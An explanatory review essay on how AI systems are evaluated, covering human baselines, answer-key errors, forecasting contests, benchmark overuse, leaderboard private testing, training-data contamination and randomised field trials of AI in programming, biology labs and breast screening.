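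In practice the two camps are closer than this suggests. Hernández-Orallo is one of the researchers behind the population scales, which use written descriptions to define an ability and use people only to set the size of the steps. This compromise works as long as the items that are hard for people are also hard for machines. Romero and colleagues cite earlier work in which models failed more often at sums and anagrams that people find harder. But the match is far from perfect. Each model Kang and colleagues tested solved between 32 and 71 of the 960 image questions that most people got wrong even with unlimited time. For the stronger models, three-quarters of these came from just three benchmarks, including V\*, so many of the questions may test visual perception more than reasoning.

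### Beating people or helping them

In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) object to the convention of considering a problem solved when an AI system working alone beats the human baseline. They argue that this goal steers developers towards replacing people and neglects qualities a good colleague needs, such as asking useful questions, admitting uncertainty and helping others learn. They want evaluators to measure what a person and an AI system achieve together.

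The system that performs best alone can be the wrong choice for working with a person. Suppose mail sorter X gets 900 of 1,000 letters right, and all 100 of its mistakes are among the 150 handwritten ones. Sorter Y gets 950 right, so it ranks higher on a leaderboard, but its 50 mistakes could be anywhere. A clerk who is right 94% of the time can re-sort 150 letters. Working with X, she takes the handwritten letters and gets 141 of them right, which brings the total to 991. Working with Y, she can't tell which letters are likely to be wrong, and whichever 150 she takes, the total stays at about 950.

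Kulveit and colleagues describe two findings that testing a model by itself would not have revealed. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that making an AI system as accurate as possible can make a human-AI team perform worse, because people struggle to predict when the system will be wrong. Chen and Chan found that the way people use a language model matters in creative work. Non-experts came closer to expert quality when the model commented on their drafts, but experts did worse when it wrote the main content, because they stuck too closely to its version.

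Kulveit and colleagues admit that testing AI systems in teams with people is slow and expensive. They would keep standalone tests for cheap screening, use simulated people while a system is still being designed, and save real participants for systems close to release. They warn that today's simulated people probably show too little fatigue, emotion and bias.

This argument is partly about what AI should be for, and scores can't settle that. A firm that wants to do without clerks needs to know how accurate the system is on its own. Pairing a person with the system also helps only while the person has something to add. If a system sorts 99% of letters correctly and its few mistakes are unpredictable, a clerk who is right 94% of the time will usually make the results worse by overruling it.

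### When the experts' answers are wrong

Once a system is better than the people who wrote the answer key, their mistakes lower its score. If the clerk mislabelled six of the 200 test letters, a perfect sorter would score 97%, while one that had learned to repeat her mistakes would score 100%.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists in theoretical physics for research problems with unpublished answers that a computer could check, and collected 50 for *TheoPhysEval*. They estimate that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring fields would need much longer. Many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers. One problem is to find the four-dimensional equivalent of a published result about black holes in five dimensions. It took one of the black hole paper's authors about a day, and two of the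 weaker models failed it by reusing the five-dimensional formulas.

With web search, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems for a total of $116. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, and the open models DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3 solved 27 and 21. Without web search, Astra still solved 46.

Chandra and colleagues initially marked Astra wrong on several more problems. When they went back to the specialists, who then found subtle errors in their own solutions, Astra's answer was right in every case. If there were four such problems, the original key would have given Astra 90% instead of 98%. Errors that Astra shared with the key would be harder to notice, because nobody has a reason to recheck answers that match. Two independent calculations rarely produce the same wrong number, but some specialists had used AI to help with their solutions, so not every pair was independent.

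*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) similarly reports, based on expert re-grading, that the evaluations were broken and that leading physics benchmarks were closer to saturation than their scores suggested. Errors in answer keys matter most for the strongest models. If 5% of a key is wrong, a model that scores 50% looks only slightly worse than it is, but for a model that is nearly always right, most of the apparent mistakes will be errors in the key.

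TheoPhysEval has no human baseline, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of it. Astra is therefore well beyond any individual in breadth, and on single problems it matches the specialists at the kind of calculation they chose. But calculation comes late in physics research, after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned that question into something that can be calculated. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a more tractable one when they get stuck. They have not measured this, but they point out that agents have yet to make a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Agents have solved several famous open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, but in those cases mathematicians had already specified what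 needed to be proved.

### Forecasting against amateurs and professionals

Forecasting tests need no answer key, because predictions can be checked against what happens. But a forecasting score has no meaning by itself. As Scott Alexander explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, correctly predicting every sunrise is unimpressive, so forecasters can only be judged against one another. Human forecasters therefore remain a useful comparison even if AI systems overtake them.

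The forecasting site Metaculus runs a contest, the Metaculus Cup, that both people and AI systems can enter. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held first, fourth and fifth place in the summer contest on August 20, 2026. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters. AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished in the top two places.

Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what actually happened. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points in the summer of 2026. That is equivalent to the professionals giving the actual outcome a probability of 60% and the bots giving it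 59.8%. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals led by 20 points, equivalent to 60% against 49%.

The 2026 result is a statistical tie (p = 0.935), but this doesn't prove the teams are equally good. With a difference of 0.26 points, that p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so either team could really be ahead by about six. The result does rule out a lead like the one in 2025.

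When Metaculus ranked everyone individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Within one summer, AI systems won an open contest, tied with a professional team and lost to four individual professionals. Bots and professionals also worked under different conditions. In the spring season, professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts, while bots had an hour and a half.

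In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, its own benchmark. (Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts.) Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. It said it had not found language models equal to its forecasters in work for clients, though it conceded that the sample was small. It also argued that an AI system that follows market prices will overreact to news whenever the market does. Finally, it said that Metaculus professionals had always beaten AI systems by a large margin, which was true in mid-2025 but no longer fits the 2026 results.

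In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers the matter settled for standard questions and asks how far the forecasting skill extends to other kinds, such as conditional questions about how a Democratic win in the next election would change the chance of a stock market crash. Researchers can check only part of such a forecast, because the election will have only one outcome.

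## How chasing scores shapes research

Most benchmarks have fixed answers that people can study to raise their scores, unlike forecasting questions, whose answers don't exist yet. Many people's careers or companies depend on these scores. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, machine learning researchers justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best previous result on a relevant benchmark. Hardt calls this norm the field's "iron rule".

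Critics say this pressure distorts research in three ways, and each claim needs its own evidence. They say it leads researchers to neglect qualities that nobody scores, tune their systems to the particular test, and drop approaches that can't compete yet.

### Goodhart's law with four letter sorters

Suppose the mail-order firm offers a prize for the highest score on its 200 test letters. Four builders start with the same sorter, which gets 85% of letters right and takes ten seconds per letter. Each has a month to work on it.

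| Builder | What the builder does | Test score | Accuracy on next month's letters | Seconds per letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Improves how the sorter handles letters in general | 90% | 90% | 10 |
| Ben | Tries thousands of small changes and keeps those that raise the score | 93% | 86% | 10 |
| Chloe | Makes the sorter faster | 85% | 85% | 2 |
| Dan | Starts again with a new method | 70% | 70% | 10 |

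Ben wins by tuning his sorter to the test, although Ana's will do better on real letters. Chloe gets no credit for her faster sorter, so next year she will work on accuracy instead. Dan's method would reach 97% with another year of work, but he comes last, loses his funding and abandons it.

Before the prize, nobody had a reason to do what Ben did, and a higher score reliably meant a better sorter. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people compete to raise it. A popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is too strong. If Ben's thousands of changes had gained him only a point or two, Ana would have won the prize with the best sorter. The damage depends on whether tuning is easier than real improvement, which is an empirical question.

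Of the three distortions, only tuning makes scores too high. If everyone neglects speed, the scores are accurate but narrow. If Dan gives up, every published score may be correct, but a better sorter never gets built.

### A few datasets and twelve institutions

If competition draws researchers to established tests, a few datasets should dominate each field. Koch, Denton and colleagues looked for this pattern in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), using Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning papers and the datasets they use. They counted how often papers in 133 research areas, such as image generation, used each dataset, and tracked how this changed from 2015 to 2020.

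Koch and colleagues measured how concentrated dataset use was in each area with a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. Suppose an area has five datasets and 100 uses, of which 68 go to one dataset and 8 to each of the others. Its coefficient is 0.60, the median across areas in 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each area, they estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 over the five years. In the example, that would mean the most popular dataset had gone from about 59 uses to 68. The trend was weaker in language research, where the coefficient rose or fell depending on the statistical model.

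Datasets introduced by researchers at just twelve institutions also accounted for more than half of all uses. Many areas relied on datasets borrowed from other areas. Only 7.5% of papers on image generation, for example, used a dataset designed for it. Yet most areas had created more datasets than they had borrowed, but used the new ones less. As the review by Barres and colleagues also suggested, the problem seems to be a lack of attention to new tests rather than a lack of tests.

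Koch and colleagues also acknowledge two good reasons for concentrating on a few datasets. Researchers need a common test to compare methods, and some datasets require money or private records that few institutions have. The study's counts show which datasets researchers used, but not what they would have used without the competition. They might have chosen the same few anyway because those were free and convenient. Showing that competition draws effort away from other approaches would require comparing fields or periods in which the pressure to set records differed for some unrelated reason, and the study makes no such comparison.

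In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that chasing record scores starves other research. Record scores bring prestige, citations and trust, and as competing becomes more expensive, these rewards increasingly go to the richest companies. Those companies' priorities then narrow what the rest of the field works on. Branford and Kraft stress that this can happen without wrongdoing, because each researcher who chases a record is making a defensible choice.

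But the same competition can also help outsiders. Koch and colleagues point out that a rich institution can pay to build a dataset that everyone else then uses, and that an agreed score lets researchers recognise a good result without waiting for slow peer review. Deep learning took over after 2012 partly because its lead in the ImageNet contest was so clear. A leaderboard may help a new method spread faster if it works straight away, but Dan's method in the example needs another year.

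### Hardt's defence

Hardt accepts the critics' case but thinks it leaves something unexplained. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advise restricting access to test data, but machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet and tested one model after another on it, using each result to decide what to try next. According to the usual theory, this should soon have made the scores worthless.

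Nearly a decade of fierce competition on ImageNet produced real improvements. Improvements on the smaller CIFAR-10 were also real, although Papers With Code lists more than 15,000 papers that used it, and each may have involved many unreported tests. Developers often tried new designs on CIFAR-10 because it was quick, then built larger versions of the promising ones for ImageNet. This worked because the two tests mostly ranked designs in the same order, and later retests did too. Concentrating on a few datasets was useful here because a shared test that took little compute let thousands of people discard bad ideas quickly.

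Hardt reasons that if progress in AI is real, and the field advanced mainly by competing over benchmarks, then benchmarks must in some sense have worked. This is a strong reply to the claim that chasing scores produces only higher scores. But it doesn't show that the field would have advanced more slowly under another system, because there is no machine learning field without leaderboards to compare it with. Hardt calls the success of benchmarks more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson.

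### Why reusing a test does less harm than theory predicts

Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) uses Freedman's paradox to illustrate the statistical danger of choosing a model's inputs and testing it on the same data. Suppose a researcher has records of people's blood pressure and how much they eat of hundreds of foods, none of which affects blood pressure. Some foods will still correlate with it by chance. If the researcher keeps only those foods and tests a model on the same records, the model will seem to work.

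Leaderboards allow the same mistake. Suppose a sorter only has to separate complaints from other letters. A builder submits 100 sets of random guesses for the 200 test letters, reverses the answers in every set that scores below 50%, and then takes the majority answer for each letter. The result would score about 71% on the test but would be right only half the time on new letters.

Mania, Miller and colleagues, in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, give the standard formulas for how far scores can stray from true accuracy when researchers test *k* models on *n* items:

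- √(log *k* / *n*), roughly, if they chose all the models before seeing any scores
- √(*k* / *n*), roughly, in the worst case if they used earlier scores to choose later models

With 1,000 models and 10,000 items, these come to about 3 and 32 percentage points. Researchers do look at earlier scores, so in theory they could be badly misled.

Contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, offer a way to check whether repeated submissions tune programs to the test items. Contestants submit answers for a whole test set, but until the contest ends they see only their score on the public part. The score on the remaining, private part decides the winner. Programs tuned to the public items would score lower on the private ones. Since Kaggle usually splits the items at random, the two parts should be equally difficult, which is hard to guarantee when researchers collect a new test set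 years later.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the public and private scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. They found little sign of tuning to the public items. One contest, to predict which insurance policy a customer would buy, drew 24,532 submissions scored against 59,657 public items. The worst-case formula allows an error of 64 points, but even among the top tenth of submissions, the public score was only about one point too high.

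Five of the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy had larger gaps. One had not split its items at random, three had very small test sets, and one had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum. They also found more small gaps than chance would produce, especially among the best submissions, so mild tuning probably occurred.

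This is partly because models resemble one another. Mania and colleagues compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet. On average, any two were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. When the test pictures happen to be easy for one classifier, they are usually easy for the others too, so luck raises all the scores together. Testing 1,000 similar models is therefore less likely to put one far ahead by luck than testing 1,000 unrelated ones.

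Mania and colleagues list other explanations, all of which may be partly right. Researchers often check only whether a new model beats the record, so they learn much less about the test than they could. Tests with many categories also seem harder to exploit. And nobody in an ordinary project uses every past score as efficiently as possible, as the builder with the random guesses did.

Kaggle contests are more like Hardt's ImageNet years than today's competition between language models. Contestants worked on one task, and the test answers stayed hidden. Developers of language models choose their own training data, which may include the test or thousands of similar questions. Many language-model benchmarks, such as FrontierMath and FrontierCode 2.0, are also tiny by Roelofs and colleagues' standard. The Kaggle results are good evidence that repeated scoring does little harm on a large test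 with hidden answers, but they can't rule out the other kinds of tuning.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, seems well protected against memorised answers. Visitors type any question they like, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site then gives each model a score based on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players who have not all met. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

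P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

Here *a* and *b* are the two scores. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with an 11-point lead wins about 52%.

Developers can still choose which models to enter. Singh, Nan and colleagues examined records of two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They found that Meta had tested 27 unannounced versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and that Google had tested ten. Companies could see how each version did and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models appear on the leaderboard.

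Picking the highest-scoring of many versions raises a score because that version may be better or may have been lucky with its voters. To measure luck alone, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. If those are 95% margins, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would on average score about 22 points too high.

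LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error on the two copies' scores overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit noise by publishing only its best result. LMArena's stronger point is that the gain from luck shrinks towards zero as new visitors vote. It estimates that the gain starts at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each.

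Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation that produced much larger gains, which their paper gives as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena's *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the simulated versions differ in true quality, by an amount the researchers chose arbitrarily. The simulated gain therefore mixes real improvement with luck and is a poor measure of either. LMArena's 11 points is the better estimate of luck, and even that could matter on a crowded leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, nine other models fell in the 38 points between them. At that density, 11 points correspond to two or three places.

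The 38-point gap is probably partly real, since it is slightly more than twice its standard error. LMArena thinks it is good if private testing helps a company find its best model, and The Decoder quotes its statement that helping models "optimize for millions of people's preferences" is positive. This is reasonable if the company releases the version that won and its customers want what voters prefer, but neither is guaranteed. Singh and colleagues note that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one the public can use. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different versions for different benchmarks.

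Comparing one company's best of 27 versions with another's only entry can also be unfair, because it can rank the weaker company first. LMArena responds that it published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer may enter as many versions as the site has room for. It says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. If so, smaller companies did have access, but a university laboratory with only one model to test could hardly have used it as much.

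Singh and colleagues found more direct evidence of tuning by training a model on different mixtures of data, keeping the total amount constant. As the share from Chatbot Arena rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, as Goodhart's law would predict. Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of all the questions visitors asked on Chatbot Arena, far more than most competitors.

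LMArena points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the result may not apply to votes by real people. Singh and colleagues rely on a 98.6% correlation between scores on ArenaHard and on LMArena's leaderboard. But by Goodhart's law, a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for a model trained to do well on one of the tests, which weakens their argument. The experiment shows that a developer can tune a model to this style of question, but not how many places the model would gain on the leaderboard.

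After the dispute, LMArena promised to label a score "provisional" until the released model received 2,000 new votes, if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. This would reduce the effect of luck on the score. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to limit each developer to about three versions at a time and publish every private score, which would also show how selective developers had been.

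### What the models saw in training

OpenAI provided unusually direct evidence about what models had seen in training when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each of the benchmark's programming problems, with up to 15 turns per problem to draw out anything they remembered. Each model could reproduce the original human solution or exact details of the problem for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID number.

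This proves that some of the problems leaked into training data, but not that any company cheated. The problems come from public software projects that developers routinely use as training data, so a company could train on them without meaning to. The questioning also doesn't show how many points the leak added to scores.

Engineers audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI's o3 often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned. If no model could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate progress. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included the software version that had introduced the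 unmentioned feature. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Deliberate tuning is much harder to prove. Branford and Kraft cite FrontierMath, a test that OpenAI paid for. OpenAI and Epoch AI kept the funding secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Branford and Kraft say this arrangement invalidates the idea of evaluation. The secrecy was a good reason for distrust, but it is not evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. Anthropic did not pay for the test, yet its Claude Fable 5 later led on the hardest problems, so special access is a poor explanation for the general rise in scores.

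### Studies of outdated models

Tuning makes AI look better than it is, but much of the academic literature may make it look worse. Companies competing for the top scores release new models every few weeks or months, while a study can take a year to appear. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to find 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, programming and other fields. They compared the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150.

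The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much later Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. A doctor who read that AI fails at diagnosis might not realise the researchers had tested a cheap model from two years earlier.

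The headline gap is probably too large. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of their tests, so for most of the rest Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date six months before publication. If tests usually take place earlier than that, the study compared some models with rivals that did not exist yet. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points, though researchers who record the date may also be more careful to choose recent models. Many papers also identify the model only as "ChatGPT", which the study counted as an early GPT-3.5. Choosing the version by date instead lowers the median gap from 10.45 to 9.01 points.

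The typical paper is behind the frontier in all these calculations, but Gringras and Salahshoor warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". A newer model might make the same mistakes, and nobody will know until someone repeats the test. Gringras and Salahshoor also can't say why researchers chose older models. Slow publication, the price of the best models and lack of access are all plausible reasons, and none of them depends on chasing scores. Researchers could help readers judge how dated a result is by stating the exact model, the test date and the settings. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models mention whether reasoning was switched on.

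## Field trials and forecasts checked against outcomes

Even an up-to-date score only describes what a model does on a test. To learn whether AI helps with real work, researchers run field trials in which people do a job with or without AI, assigned at random. The results so far range from a clear benefit to a slowdown. The trials differ so much in their participants, tasks and models that no single figure can summarize them.

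### Programmers who felt faster but were slower

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) reports a trial of 16 programmers doing their usual work between February and June 2025. They had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed jobs that a project needed, such as fixing a bug, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. They finished 246 jobs, averaging about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

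Becker and colleagues defined the effect of AI as:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would reduce the time their jobs took by 24%. After the trial, they estimated that it had reduced the time by 20%. The measured times were 19% longer with AI.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The plain averages differ by 34%, but the AI side happened to get slightly harder jobs in the coin tosses. The researchers corrected for this using the programmers' estimates of how long each job would take, made before the toss.

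Screen recordings show that programmers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found support for five, including the programmers' deep knowledge of their projects, the projects' size, and the AI's unreliability. They caution that the trial is too small to confirm any single reason. Someone starting a new program or working on unfamiliar code might well have saved time.

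The choice of outcome also affects the result and makes studies harder to compare. When AI was allowed, the programmers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work, so a study that counted lines would have reported a large gain. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that in a much bigger randomised trial at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, AI raised the average productivity of 4,867 developers by 26%, mostly among junior staff. But as Becker and colleagues point out, that trial counted pull requests (proposed changes to a program), which developers can produce more of by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Both trials' results could still be right, because experienced people working on code they know well have the least to gain.

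METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers". The developers estimated fairly well how long their jobs would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between estimated and actual times both with and without AI, but they misjudged the effect of AI. The trial is some evidence that coding benchmark scores overstated how useful models were in early 2025. So is METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass a benchmark's tests.

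### Why the follow-up is hard to read

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 jobs. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Developers | Tools from | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 16 | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original 16 | August 2025 onwards | −18% | −38% to +9% |
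| 47 new recruits | August 2025 onwards | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. METR believes AI had begun to save these developers time, but calls its own data very weak evidence of how much. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

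For example, a developer might have nine two-hour jobs that AI shortens by 4% each, and one 20-hour job that AI shortens to two hours. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to about 19. If the developer kept the long job out of the trial, METR would measure a saving of 4% instead of about 50%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time saved. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a 6% saving across the whole sample, or about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect.

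People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey published in May 2026 (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and estimated that it had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew that developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed. Those developers thought AI had cut their time to 80% of normal when it had raised it to 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents overestimated by the same factor, a reported threefold speedup would really be about twofold. Nobody knows whether the error has stayed that size, but even a twofold speedup is far above what the follow-up trial measured.

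### Novices in a laboratory

Programming suits language models because it is text on a screen. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI also helps with physical work. They were concerned that leading models, which beat experts on several biology benchmarks, might help an amateur make something dangerous.

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions and no teacher. Seventy-six were randomly assigned to use only the internet, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

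The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

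Several other results suggest that AI helped. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group got that far. After the trial, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none.

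Novices gained more from AI when they worked only on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models more than tripled novices' accuracy on biology tests, from about 5% to over 17%. That increase is above the top of the range in the laboratory study. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and tasks, but it fits the suspicion that written tests overstate how much AI helps in the laboratory. Novices did not gain on a computer-based test that required long written answers, where they scored 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without it, which is statistically similar.

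Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap between benchmark and laboratory results. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Novices may also fail to use all of a model's capabilities, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap. The models also contributed to the gap, as they often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because manual techniques are easier to show than to describe.

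### AI in breast screening

The most favourable trial tested a specialised system instead of a chatbot. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every X-ray in the group screened without AI. In the AI group, the software assigned each X-ray to one or two readers and helped the radiologists spot cancers.

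*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so false alarms did not increase. An earlier analysis of the same trial found that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ecancer.

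The trial mainly tested whether screening with AI would miss more cancers that were then found between screenings. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that AI was at most 20% worse, and the result narrowly met that standard. This is good evidence that hospitals can save radiologists' time without missing many more cancers, but weaker evidence for ecancer's statement that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%.

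Reading X-rays is unusually close to a benchmark task because each examination is a separate item and later diagnoses show which answers were right. A test on stored X-rays could have given a fair idea of how well the software spots cancer, but it could not have shown how radiologists would respond to its advice or how much work it would save them.

### Research tasks that OpenAI hands to its agents

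A general-purpose model can be good at one part of a job and poor at another. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without help. In October 2026, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A manager could not have told which of these jobs to delegate from a model's overall programming score alone.

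These figures come from real work, but there was no comparison group, and researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the progress if they delegate harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstates it if they have learned which tasks the agents handle well. A benchmark with fixed items avoids this problem, which is an advantage when comparing two dates.

### A benchmark checked against real decisions

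Most organisations change how they work without running a trial first. In July 2025, for example, Australia's Commonwealth Bank said it would hand the work of 45 customer-service staff to an AI voice bot. The staff union then reported that calls were rising, and in August the bank reversed the decision. The bank couldn't observe how many calls it would have had without the bot.

Siddiqui and Perera (2026), in *RehearsalBench*, used this case to introduce a benchmark built on simulated bank call centres. A simulator can replay the same calls with and without a change, so its makers know the exact effect of the change within the simulation. Language models read the bank's reports and forecast what would happen if it added a voice bot, for example, or cut two staff. For each effect they give a range that should contain the right answer 80% of the time. In simplified form, the penalty is:

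penalty = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the range misses

If the true effect is 0.1, a range from 0 to 0.3 gets a penalty of 0.3, which is its width. A range from 0.4 to 0.6 is narrower but misses by 0.3, and the miss is multiplied by ten, so its penalty is 0.2 + 3 = 3.2. The best forecasters give narrow ranges only when they have good reason to be confident.

Siddiqui and Perera then asked 12 models to forecast the effects of 33 real changes. Sixteen were in open-source software teams that had adopted AI coding tools, and the rest came from call centres and workplace trials. The models ranked in nearly the same order as on the benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.92. When two models differed on the real changes, the one with the higher benchmark score was better 89% of the time. The more expensive model was better 67% of the time, and the one ranked higher on LMArena's leaderboard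 was better 60% of the time.

The correlation of 0.92 is uncertain. Its confidence interval starts at 0.50, and leaving out the two changes at an American bank lowers the correlation to 0.73. The models might also have memorised the outcomes of some changes. In a first check, at least one model identified the source of 37 of the 38 candidate cases. Siddiqui and Perera disguised most of the cases more heavily and excluded a model from any case whose outcome it seemed to have memorised. When they also left out every case whose source a model had identified, the correlation was still 0.83. Siddiqui works for the company Afterflow, and outsiders can't rerun the test because the simulator is private.

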